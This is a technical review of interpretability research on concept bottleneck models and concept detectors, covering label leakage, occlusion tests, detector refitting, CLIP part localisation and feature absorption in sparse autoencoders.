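The models' outputs also stay close to the species lists. One of the two models was a concept embedding model (CEM), which shows the user a probability for each concept but passes a longer list of numbers per concept to its final layer. For each photograph, Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's 112 probabilities to yes or no and found the species with the most similar class-level list. The rounded outputs differed from that list in only about 4 concepts on average, and the list belonged to the right species in 70.5% of photographs.

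### Narrowing what a score can depend on

To measure how much the concept scores reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict which of 200 species was pictured. As a reference, they trained classifiers on the workers' per-image answers, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. Scores that support much higher accuracy contain information that those answers don't. This could be legitimate detail, such as a shade of red that a yes or no can't express, or evidence about the species from elsewhere in the picture.

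The researchers then limited how much of the photograph each score could use. ResNet-50's last layer can combine information from the whole image, whereas BagNet, a related network, computes the features at each location from one small square. Each concept's score is then its best match over all the squares.

| Width of the region behind a score | Species accuracy from the scores | Concept accuracy |
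|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

With 33-pixel squares, the scores contain about as much information about the species as the workers' answers do. Much of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to come from combining distant parts of the picture. But the smallest squares also remove legitimate evidence, since a wing pattern doesn't fit into 9 pixels, and the networks may differ in more than the size of the region. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, because the species task pushed the scores away from the concepts.

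Small squares also let one look up which square produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues counted a score as well placed if the centre of its square was within about 34 pixels of the named part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They compared a model trained on class-level labels with one trained on the per-image answers.

| Part that the concept names | Well placed, class-level labels | Well placed, per-image labels |
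|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

A low figure for the body shows only that the best match was somewhere else. The squares show that, under class-level labels, the strongest matches for concepts unrelated to the head were often heads. This makes sense because a bird's head is a good guide to its species, and the species determines every class-level label. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description, such as a black wing and a black crown. The square was nearer to the right part in 52% of cases under class-level labels and 57% under per-image labels, compared with 50% by chance.

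These tests included only photographs in which the part was visible and the detector correctly reported the concept. This means the detector often used the head even when the wing was visible. Hiding the wing would remove little of the information such a detector uses.

### Blurring the part

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part each concept refers to and compared the drop in the score with the drop under control masks. They did this only for concepts labelled as present.

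| | 33-pixel model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the score | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall beyond that of a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Fall beyond that of a mask on an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species answer changes when the named part is blurred | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two models' scores measure different things, so the first model is not necessarily 13 times as sensitive as the second. The first model's score is a cosine similarity, while the second's is a probability. A fall of 0.034 in probability from 0.98 lowers the underlying logit by about 1.0, but the same fall from 0.50 lowers it by only 0.14. The models also had different networks and image crops, and the tests used different sets of image-concept pairs.

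Comparisons within a column are safer. A random mask produces half of CEM's small fall, and blurring an unrelated part produces nearly all of it (0.031 of 0.034). Even in the 33-pixel model, blurring an unrelated part produces about two thirds of the fall. CEM's species answer changed in almost a fifth of cases, so the blur affected the network even though the displayed concepts hardly changed. How often a random mask would have changed the species answer is unknown.

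Blurring a part doesn't fully hide its colour, and many CUB concepts are colours. A blurred red belly is still reddish, so a detector could be right to keep part of its score.

### Masks and adversarial changes

A solid mask removes the colour as well. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues covered bird parts with black and measured how much the concept outputs changed. In a standard bottleneck model, the output changed by an average of 0.113 when they covered the part a concept named and 0.107 when they covered an unrelated part. For CEM, the averages were 0.035 and 0.034. Masks in the average colour of the training images gave the same pattern. When the researchers covered the tail, confident answers about its colour barely changed, even with a mask radius of 30% of the image's width.

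The averages include concepts that were already absent from the image. For example, covering a brown belly can't remove the concept "red belly", so such cases lower all the averages. They don't explain why covering the named part had no more effect than covering an unrelated part. The gap was wider on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were whole objects such as bowls (0.144 versus 0.095).

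Raman and colleagues also ran a much harsher, adversarial test on drawings of squares and triangles. They left the pixels of one shape alone and searched for changes elsewhere that would alter the output for that shape as much as possible. For a seven-layer model with perfect accuracy, the search could move the output across its full range, from 0 to 1. Yet the same model did well under ordinary masks. Covering the shape being detected changed the output by 0.50, while covering another shape changed it by 0.05. The adversarial test shows that outside pixels can control a score, which is a security concern, but it is poor evidence that they normally do.

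### The same effect in CLIP

CLIP-based detectors get their concepts from captioned images instead of CUB's labels, but their scores for a part also barely depend on whether the part is visible. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak and colleagues also scored images of another class that never has the part. The table compares their average score with those for the class that typically has it:

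| Images | Part visible | Part not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

For ImageNet, the average score fell by 0.17 when the part was not visible and by about 4.5 when the class changed. The failure rate, the share of comparisons in which images where the part was not visible scored higher, was 40% for monuments and ImageNet and 50% for birds, the rate expected from guessing.

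The two groups from the same class also differ in framing. A part is often missing because the photographer took a close-up, and Kazmierczak and colleagues think close-ups raise CLIP's scores. The true effect of visibility may therefore be somewhat larger than it appears in the table. Matching the photographs by how much of the frame the object fills would help test this.

### A proxy, an inference or a rewarded guess

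A score that stays high when the part is hidden has at least three possible explanations. The detector may have recognised the species and given the score typical of that species. It may have inferred the hidden part from visible ones. Or the training labels may have marked hidden parts as present, so that training rewarded guessing. The third explains why the detector learned to respond this way, so it can be true together with either of the others.

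Cardinals can separate the first two, if the class-level label is "red belly" even for the mostly brown females. The table gives the answers to expect from four kinds of detector:

| Photograph | Responds to the belly only | Recognises the species | Responds to red plumage anywhere | Infers the belly only when it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, belly in view | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Male, from behind | no | yes | yes | yes |
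| Female, belly in view | no | yes | no | no |
| Female, from behind | no | yes | no | no |
| Male, belly edited to brown | no | yes | yes | no |

The usual masking test, in the second row, doesn't distinguish between the last three detectors. Testing on females identifies the one that recognises the species. Only the edited male distinguishes a detector that uses other plumage just when the part is hidden from one that always uses it. A detector that does so only when the part is hidden could be useful in a driving system, provided the user knows that some answers are inferences.

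To test whether the original labels rewarded guessing, one can retrain the same network on the same images, with each image labeled individually. If they did, the detector should then report fewer hidden or untypical parts.

Even accurate per-image labels might not remove a proxy if concepts occur together often enough. Raman and colleagues give a bound for a detector that never uses the concept's own part and works only from other concepts. Suppose there are s clues, each of which predicts the right answer with an error of at most α and occurs in at least a fraction β of images. Then some rule based on the clues alone has

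error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that an image contains none of the clues. With six clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.6⁶, or about 10%. The second term is right only if the clues occur independently. If they tend to appear in the same images, more images will have none, and the error can exceed this bound.

### Birds with one untypical feature

Photographs of birds with features unusual for their species are rare. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses generated images, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given this prompt, so the researchers generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird for which the feature was easier to draw, and tied the two together in the early steps of generation. A vision-language model and human reviewers then removed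 failed images, leaving 38,400 images of 33 species, with 768 combinations of species and feature.

The altered part is in view, as in the last row of the cardinal table. The results below are for models trained on CUB:

| | Reports the new feature | Still reports the original one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, class-level labels | 41% | 48% |
| Standard model, per-image labels | 33% | 26% |
| CEM, class-level labels | 46% | 13% |
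| People | 94% | 3% |

The first model was 96% accurate on the same kinds of concept in real CUB photographs, yet it reported the removed feature in almost half of the generated images. This fits a detector that relies partly on the species or other plumage, but not entirely, since it stopped reporting the feature in the rest of the images.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model found the new feature less often than the 50% expected by chance. That figure assumes yes and no are equally likely, so a detector that rarely outputs yes will fall below it whichever feature it responds to. One model in their comparison found the new feature in 0.4% of images and never reported the old one, so it output no almost every time. The rates for the new and old features should therefore be read together. A useful control would be to run the detectors on generated birds with no altered feature, to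 check that the artificial images aren't confusing them.

Per-image labels cut reports of the missing feature from 48% to 26%, which suggests that class-level labels had rewarded the model for guessing. But the model also found fewer of the new features, so part of the drop may be because it answered no more often in general. The labels also can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP and five similar models show the effect without having learned from CUB's labels. When they had to choose one option for a feature, they picked the original in 18% to 27% of images, compared with 9% by chance. They may have learned something similar from captions, since people who write "a blue jay" rarely mention which parts are out of view.

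### Whether extra information is harmful

Leakage occurs when a concept's representation contains information beyond the concept itself. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a threat to interpretability and measures two forms: extra information about the final answer and about other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces it to the training objective. Training requires the part of the model assigned to "red belly" to predict that concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information, which in the extreme could be the entire photograph. A person who corrects the concept may then overwrite unrelated information and change the predicted species for the wrong reason.

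Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. No model can recognise reptiles reliably from a list that omits scales, unless it gets information about scales some other way. Leakage is benign, on this view, if it meets two conditions. Let X be the image, Y the right answer, C the true concepts and R the extra information. I(Y; R | C) is the amount that R reveals about Y to someone who already knows C. The first condition is

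I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so the extra information covers everything relevant that the concepts leave out. The second is that whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the component that a person changes when correcting it. A correction then alters the concept and leaves the rest alone.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on only 22 of CUB's concepts and gave it 500 additional units with no assigned meaning. An extra training term penalised the model for naming the wrong species after its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones. The model identified the species 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a strict model limited to the 22 concepts, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts also helped it more than it helped the strict model. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about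 as many as two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

The results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, although some leaky models became almost impossible to correct when the list of concepts was incomplete and the extra term was missing. The results also don't show that the concept scores respond to the right part of the bird. The CUB audit found that agreement with the labels can't show this, and the final layer's weights can't either. If the "red belly" score tracks the head, a model can give it a sensible weight and still mislead a person who looks at the belly. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn misleading shortcuts, but leaves this aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

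Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show how corrections can fail. Their models sorted drawings of robots into two types. Correcting all the concepts raised a standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when those concepts were the ones that truly determined the type. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, replacing the model's outputs with those labels lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own outputs to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount, even though no concept answer changed. The final layer had been using other information encoded in the exact probabilities, perhaps in the difference between 0.91 and 0.97.

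The two findings are compatible because the extra training term prepares the final layer for corrected values. Whether leakage is harmless depends on where it is. Five hundred unnamed units only make the explanation incomplete, but species information inside the "red belly" score makes it false for anyone who takes the score as a statement about the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues take a similar position and want researchers to find out where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

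### Repairs and what they cost

Training on per-image labels moved the wing and body scores closer to the right parts, but it made species recognition worse:

| Model | Species accuracy, class-level labels | Species accuracy, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model | 73% | 58% |
| CEM | 77% | 68% |
| 33-pixel model, from its scores | 43% | 25% |

CEM's concept accuracy figures of 95% before the repair and 80% after it are not directly comparable, because they were measured against different labels. Measured against the per-image answers, CEM scored 81% after training on class-level labels and 80% after training on the per-image answers. So the repair changed where the scores came from but did not make them agree better with the workers, probably because the answers were noisy, with only one worker supplying each. Collecting several careful answers per photograph might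 achieve both, but would cost much more.

Restricting scores to small squares makes this mistake easy to see but does not prevent it by itself, because the detector can still use a square on the head to report the belly.

For CLIP, Kazmierczak and colleagues devised a repair called CHILI that needs no retraining. A CLIP score is approximately a sum of contributions from patches of the image, which reach the final result through many attention heads, the units that combine information across patches. CHILI compares each attention head's map of contributions with human outlines of the parts and gives it the weight

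w = average of (1 − e^(−α × IoU))

where IoU is the overlap between the map and the outline, and α sets how quickly the weight rises. If α is 5, an overlap of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.86 and an overlap of 0.02 gives 0.10. The new score is the weighted sum, which favours attention heads that respond to the part itself over those that respond to its surroundings.

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the new score separates images with the part from images without it. The AUC is the chance that a random image with the part scores higher than a random image without it. It rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for monuments, from 0.50 to 0.60 for ImageNet and from 0.49 to 0.53 for birds, which is still close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Bottleneck models built on the new scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

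Among other training changes, Raman and colleagues tried stopping early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images, but none of these greatly reduced the influence of outside pixels without also lowering accuracy. More varied combinations of concepts in the training data made the outputs more consistent between images with the same concept label. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that removes everything from a concept's component except what its label determines. With class-level labels, however, the species determines the label, so a detector that recognises the species from the head could satisfy the penalty perfectly.

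A simpler option, which these studies did not test, would be to use CUB's visibility records to train a second detector for "belly in view" and fit the colour detector only on photographs that show the belly. The model could then report "red belly", "no red belly" or "belly not visible". Any guess based on the species would go in a separate output, where a user can recognise it as a guess.

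## When the detector misses a concept that is partly visible

In one photograph, a hedge covers half of a wheel, but part of the tyre and rim shows between the leaves. Everyone who looks at the photograph agrees that there is a wheel, but the detector outputs "no". This is a false negative under both labelling rules. It is the opposite of the error in the previous section, where the detectors reported parts that the image didn't show.

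When a detector misses a partly visible concept, either its training examples were too narrow or the network has lost the information the detector needs. Refitting the detector with a wider range of examples can fix the first problem in minutes. Fixing the second problem requires using another layer, another network or a larger image.

Two simpler causes are worth ruling out first. The annotators may have judged the photograph at full size, while ResNet-50 receives it shrunk to 224 pixels across. A tyre that is obvious at 4,000 pixels can be a few grey dots after shrinking, so annotators should look at the shrunken version. The other possible cause is a threshold that is too strict. If half-hidden wheels score lower than clear ones but still higher than hedges with no wheel, the weights work and only the threshold needs lowering. An AUC near 1, calculated on hedge photographs alone, points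 to this cause.

### Refitting the detector on the same activations

The decisive comparison uses two detectors that read the same activations and differ only in their training examples:

1. Collect photographs in which the wheel is partly hidden but people can recognise it, and photographs with the same kinds of obstacle and no visible wheel. Keep half of each for testing, with all the photographs of one car in the same half.
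2. Run everything through the network without changing it, and store the activations from several layers.
3. At each layer, fit one detector on clear photographs only.
4. Fit a second detector in the same way, but replace half of the clear photographs with obstructed ones. The total stays the same, so an improvement can't come from extra data.
5. Compare the two on the test photographs.

Suppose the results at one layer look like this. (The last column belongs to a badly designed version of the experiment.)

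| Test photographs | Original detector | Refitted detector | Refitted, but every hedge in training had a wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 partly hidden wheels | 60 missed (30%) | 20 missed (10%) | 14 missed (7%) |
| 200 clear wheels | 10 missed (5%) | 12 missed (6%) | 12 missed (6%) |
| 200 hedges with no visible wheel | 8 false alarms (4%) | 10 false alarms (5%) | 70 false alarms (35%) |

The refitted detector misses a third as many partly hidden wheels as the original and does about as well on everything else, so the activations contained the information and the original detector was too narrow. Both detectors run on the same photographs, so the photographs where they disagree matter most in comparing them. If the new detector finds 45 wheels that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one found, luck is an implausible explanation, because two equally good detectors would each find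 about half of those 50.

If the refitted detector still misses about 30%, the next step is to try detectors at other layers. If one works at a middle layer but not at the last, the network had the information and discarded it. Failure at every layer is harder to interpret. There may be too few partly hidden examples, which can be checked by fitting on half of them. If going from 50 to 100 examples lowered the miss rate from 34% to 28%, more examples would probably lower it further. Pooling may have diluted a small piece of tyre, in which case a rule that scores each location separately, as in Net2Vec, could find it. A weighted sum may also be too simple, so a small nonlinear detector is worth trying. If that fails too, the network has probably lost the information.

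One detector of military vehicles seems to have been too narrow. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), a linear probe on a CLIP model correctly classified 84.0% of vehicles, 28.4 points more than the model achieved with its ordinary text-based scores. But a summary score for robustness to snow-like specks fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, and the probe's accuracy dropped quickly once anything covered part of the vehicle. The paper suggests that the probe had overfitted to features of clean images. Refitting it on partly covered vehicles would test that.

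### Keeping the new detector from learning the hedge

The last column of the table shows how refitting can go wrong. If every hedge in the training photographs had a wheel behind it, leaves would be good evidence for "wheel", and refitting could change the foliage weight of the detector in the first section from −1 to a positive number. Misses would fall to 7%, the lowest figure in the table. Anyone who measured only misses would choose this detector, even though it would report wheels in a third of all hedges.

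The main way to keep the detector from treating a hedge as a sign of a wheel is to train on as many hedges without a visible wheel as with one. Some of the photographs without a visible wheel should show a car whose wheels are completely hidden by the hedge, or the detector could learn that a hedge and a car together mean a wheel. The amount and position of the leaves should also match across the two kinds of photograph. If fully covered wheels always have more leaves in front of them than half-covered ones, the detector can use the quantity of leaves instead. Pasting the same cut-out hedge into both kinds of photograph solves most of this problem.

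It also helps to test on obstacles that were not in the training photographs. A detector trained on wheels behind hedges that also finds them behind railings, bins and passing people has probably learned something about wheels. In a single photograph, if the detector is responding to the wheel, masking the visible piece of tyre should lower the score more than masking an equal area of leaves as a control.

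### When three quarters of the image is missing

In *The JEPA Predictor*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) measured how much a refitted detector can recover as more of the image is hidden. They covered 25%, 56% or 77% of each photograph with a central rectangle. They left six networks unchanged and fitted a new linear classifier for each network at each level of masking, using images with that much hidden. The classes were whole objects, either nine broad ImageNet categories or 120 dog breeds.

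Even with a classifier fitted for the right level, accuracy fell as more of the image was hidden. On the nine categories, CLIP's accuracy fell from 92.7% with a quarter of the image hidden to 73.6% with 77% hidden. DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, fell less, from 97.8% to 88.6%. Accuracy may have fallen because the rectangle hid information needed to identify the category.

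The second half of the study shows that this conclusion would be wrong. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a network that learns by predicting the activations of hidden regions from those of visible ones. It consists of an encoder, which produces the activations, and a predictor, which fills in the missing ones. People normally discard the predictor after training. Nguyen and Nguyen kept it as a completion module and attached it to other networks. For CLIP, the steps are:

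1. CLIP computes activations for the visible patches.
2. A linear map, fitted once on 500 complete images, converts them into the form that the predictor accepts.
3. The predictor supplies activations for the hidden patches.
4. A linear classifier reads the average over all patches, visible and predicted.

The table gives CLIP's accuracy with the predictor from I-JEPA, one of the two JEPA networks in the study.

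| | 25% hidden | 56% hidden | 77% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine categories** | | | |
| CLIP alone, one classifier per level | 92.7% | 85.1% | 73.6% |
| With the module, one classifier per level | 94.7% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| With the module, one classifier for all levels | 94.9% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| **Dog breeds** | | | |
| CLIP alone, one classifier per level | 50.6% | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| With the module, one classifier per level | 51.8% | 50.1% | 52.1% |
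| With the module, one classifier for all levels | 51.0% | 51.1% | 52.9% |

The module computes its output only from CLIP's activations for the visible patches, so those activations must have contained enough information to tell the categories apart. A linear classifier on their average couldn't extract that information. A simple detector's failure is therefore weaker evidence of lost information than it seems, even after the detector is refitted on the right kind of image.

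The linear map does not improve accuracy by itself, since CLIP with the map and no predictor reached 71.6% at the heaviest masking. Simply filling the gaps does not explain the gain either. When Nguyen and Nguyen filled each gap in I-JEPA's own activations with an average of the five most similar visible patches, accuracy was 25 points lower than with the predictor.

In the table, accuracy on the nine categories with the module rises as more of the image is hidden, and hiding the middle three quarters of a photograph doesn't reduce accuracy in recognising dog breeds. This is odd, because hiding more of an image can't add information. The predictor was trained with about 75% of patches hidden, so its output may be most readable at that level. Repeating the test on photographs that I-JEPA certainly never trained on would show whether memory plays a part.

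A single classifier for all three levels did about as well as three separate ones, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how much of a wheel will be hidden in a new image. It was trained on every image at all three levels, so it had more examples than each separate classifier. Nguyen and Nguyen tested the single classifier only with the module attached.

The study leaves some questions about wheel detectors unanswered. In a pilot, a classifier fitted on complete images fell almost to chance on completed activations, but completed activations differ from ordinary ones in more than the missing patches. The five comparison conditions don't include a classifier fitted on complete images and tested on masked ones without the module, which is the original wheel detector's situation. The gain also depends on the shape of the obstacle. When the hidden 56% consisted of scattered patches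 instead of one block, I-JEPA alone reached 98.2% and its predictor added only 0.4 points. A loose hedge is closer to scattered patches, though a wheel is so small that a few leaves can cover it entirely. A module that fills in what usually goes under a car may also fill in a wheel that isn't there. Photographs of cars with their wheels removed would test for this.

### Part detectors that vote from visible neighbours

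In *Deep Voting*, an older design aimed directly at partly hidden parts, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017) built detectors for 133 parts of six kinds of vehicle, such as the wheel of a car or the chimney of a train. They argued that no training set could cover every possible obstacle, so they trained only on unobstructed vehicles. This also prevents the detectors from learning to respond to an obstacle, such as a hedge, instead of the part.

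The detector adds two layers to an existing network. The first compares the activations at each location with 256 learned templates for small visual patterns, such as a headlight or a windscreen. A poor match counts as zero rather than as evidence against anything. During training, the program discards a random half of the matches so the detector learns to work with incomplete evidence.

The second layer combines the matches by voting. In a side view of a car, a headlight often appears about 64 pixels to one side of a wheel and 48 pixels above it, so a match for "headlight" adds to the wheel score at the corresponding spot. Votes can come from anywhere in a 15 by 15 block of grid locations. If leaves cover half the wheel, votes from the headlight, the wheel arch and the visible half can still produce a high wheel score.

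The researchers tested the detectors by pasting two, three or four unrelated objects onto each vehicle at random positions. They compared two versions with Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which falls with both missed parts and false detections.

| Share of the vehicle hidden | Faster R-CNN | Voting | Voting, with surroundings |
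|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| 20–40% | 48.3 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| 40–60% | 35.0 | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| 60–80% | 23.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |

The lead over Faster R-CNN grows as more of the object is hidden. When the researchers added the correct regions to Faster R-CNN's proposals by hand, its score at the heaviest level of occlusion rose only from 23.0 to 24.2, so the obstacles mostly disturbed its classification rather than its region proposals.

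Voting deliberately uses a proxy. In one example, a bird completely covers a car's licence plate and the detector still marks the spot. This counts as correct in the test, as it should under the inferred-presence rule, but it means that some of the gain comes from parts that are fully hidden. Without separate scores for partly and fully covered parts, it is unclear how much comes from the partly visible ones.

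### One detector per image

Refitting may show that a single detector can't work well for both clear and half-hidden wheels, because improving it on one makes it worse on the other. That would happen if the network represents the two differently. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* describes a way to examine this directly, by fitting a separate list of weights to each image and studying how the lists are spread, whereas the older Net2Vec fits one list to all the images of a concept.

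For one photograph, someone outlines the concept. As in Net2Vec, a list of weights v gives a heat map, which the program enlarges and converts into numbers s between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, it chooses v to make the following as large as possible:

average over pixels of [α × s × c + (1 − α) × (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

The factor α is the share of the image outside the outline. If a wheel fills 4% of the picture, α is 0.96, so each wheel pixel counts 24 times as much as a background pixel. Without this weighting, an empty map would score well on any small part.

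The resulting v is meant as a detector for only one photograph, but comparing it with the v's from other photographs is useful. If the v's of all cars are close together, "car" is roughly one direction in the network's activations, and a single detector should be enough. If they form separate clusters, the network has several versions of "car", and the average of each cluster can serve as a detector for that version.

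The researchers tried this on six networks, using 3,212 outlined objects from everyday photographs. "Car" split into near, middle-distance and distant cars in two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, but only into near and middle-distance cars in four image classifiers. The researchers suspect that the classifiers had seen mostly large, central objects in training and that their coarse deeper layers lose small ones. They chose the number of clusters by hand and judged the result by eye, so the three-way split is only a plausible interpretation.

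The results support the idea that a single direction loses some information about a concept. The average over all images of a concept was worse at locating it than Net2Vec, while the cluster averages did about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better. But the comparison used the best-matching cluster average for each image, which isn't possible with Net2Vec.

Clusters also mix concepts. In the last layer of Swin, the best case on the everyday photographs, 61% of the v's belonged to the most common concept in their cluster, compared with 22% in the last layer of DETR. Cars, trucks and buses overlapped because some objects had both labels, "car" and "truck", on the same region, and because "truck" covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, which look quite different. A wheel detector's misses could have either cause, and the remedy for both is to change the labels.

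To find unusual images, the method adds up the distances from one v to all the others for the same concept:

total distance of v = Σ ‖v − v′‖

The images with the largest totals are the outliers, and a person inspects them. An image can be an outlier because of a bad outline, blur, a rare pose or an unfamiliar background. The researchers assume that networks are more likely to fail on such images. For the wheel detector, if partly hidden wheels appear in 20% of the photographs but 60% of the outliers, the network represents them unusually.

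A v that works is weak evidence on its own. ResNet-50's last block has 49 locations with 2,048 activations each, so v has far more weights than there are locations, and some set of weights will pick out almost any region, including a patch of sky. The researchers argue that such a simple rule can't overfit much, but with so many weights it surely can. Resemblance between v's from different photographs is stronger evidence. However, each v separates the concept from the background of its own photograph, so images can also cluster by setting. People, for example, grouped partly by sport. Half-hidden wheels might form a cluster only because they all have leaves around them, which could be tested with photographs of unobstructed wheels next to hedges.

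If the half-hidden wheels form their own cluster, the simplest repair is to add a second detector for them and count a wheel as present when either detector finds one. If they are scattered, no single set of weights will work for all of them, so refitting a linear detector will probably not help much.

### Errors in the encoder and errors in the final layer

The same question arises when a whole classifier is wrong. Its last layer is a linear rule on the activations below, so a mistake can come from poor activations or from a last layer that misclassifies good ones. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used CLIP to distinguish these two causes in a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They call all the layers before the last one the encoder.

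First they learned a linear map from the encoder's activations to CLIP's:

mapped activations = M × activations + d

Then they took the 163 test images that the classifier got wrong and kept the 145 that CLIP got right by itself. For each one, they passed the encoder's activations through the map and used CLIP to choose a class by comparing the result with the class names. If the choice was right, they considered the activations good enough and attributed the error to the final layer. If it was wrong, they attributed the error to the encoder. One misclassified ship came out as "frog", so they counted it as an encoder error. Another came out as "ship" although the classifier had labeled it "dog", so they counted it as a final-layer error.

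By this method, 61 of the errors came from the encoder and 84 from the final layer. The classifier got 28 of the 502 trucks in the test set wrong, and CLIP recognised 22 of those. Eight of those 22 were encoder errors and 14 were final-layer errors.

To find out which concepts were involved, the researchers compared pairs of words, checking, for example, whether a truck's mapped activations were closer to "wheels" than to "tail". The share of images that passed such checks differed from the share for correctly classified trucks by an average of 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the final-layer errors. Several checks with "wheels" and "text" showed the largest gaps among the encoder errors, and the researchers suggest that the network has trouble with those two concepts. The finding about wheels is at best a hint, however, because there were only eight encoder errors, and one image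 changes a share by 0.125. Chance alone would make the average difference for these eight images about 1.3 times that for the 14 final-layer errors, and the observed ratio is 1.5.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they scrambled some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder. When they scrambled weights in the final layer, it attributed 98% to that layer. But when they damaged one middle block of the encoder, it attributed only 28% to the encoder. Perhaps the damaged activations still distinguished the classes, but in a form that the final layer had not been trained to use. A "final-layer error" in this method means that some other linear rule can recover the right answer from the activations. A successful refit of a wheel detector shows the same thing, and neither result proves that the layers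 below are undamaged.

Refitting is the better choice for wheels. CLIP's scores barely differ between visible and hidden parts, so they are a poor test of whether activations show half a wheel.

### A text example: the unit that skips some words

Detectors for text can have similar gaps, though no obstacle covers anything. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another model's activations as a sum of a few units from a large collection. If x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the rewritten one, a common version minimises

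‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the units' strengths)

The second term keeps most units at zero for any given input. People then name each unit after the inputs that activate it, which makes it a concept detector trained without labels.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented unit for words that begin with "s". It is active for "sand", "sun", "sea" and four other words, but not for "short" and "small", which a second unit covers, or "sound", which a third covers. This is feature absorption, where a general unit stops responding to inputs that more specific units have come to cover. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a unit for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages.

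The cause is the second term of the formula. Suppose a word's activations combine two directions, "starts with a" and "starts with ab", which are perpendicular and have length 1. With two separate units, each at a strength of 1, the second term is 2λ. A single unit that points halfway between the two directions reproduces the activations equally well at a strength of √2, which lowers the term to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined unit for "ab" words, and the general "a" unit stays at zero for them.

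According to *Tree SAE* (2026), Chanin and colleagues introduced the usual test for absorption in 2024. It finds the direction for a first letter in the model's original activations, picks the units that best predict that letter, and looks for words on which those units fail. A failure alone doesn't count as absorption. For complete absorption, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the main units must be practically zero and another unit must supply at least 40% of the signal along the letter's direction.

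Most recently, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*) trained autoencoders of different sizes on a text-embedding model from Google and looked for the unit that best marked words beginning with "a". The table shows how often that unit was active for four groups of those words.

| Units in the autoencoder | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
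| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The unit in the middle row looks like an "a" detector that misses most "a" words. Separate units covered 87% of the "ab" words, 89% of the "ap" words and 78% of the "as" words, and each of those units pointed partly in the "a" direction.

Peng and colleagues explain the return of the general unit by the number of units available. With very few, one unit has to cover the whole family. With somewhat more, it is most efficient to give each subgroup a combined unit. With enough, the autoencoder has room for a general unit as well as specific ones. This result contradicts earlier work suggesting that larger autoencoders simply break concepts into ever finer pieces. But the autoencoders also differed in how many units they could use at once. The largest could use 128, while the one with 2,048 units could use only 32. When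 the researchers allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The limit on simultaneous units therefore seems to matter more than the total number of units.

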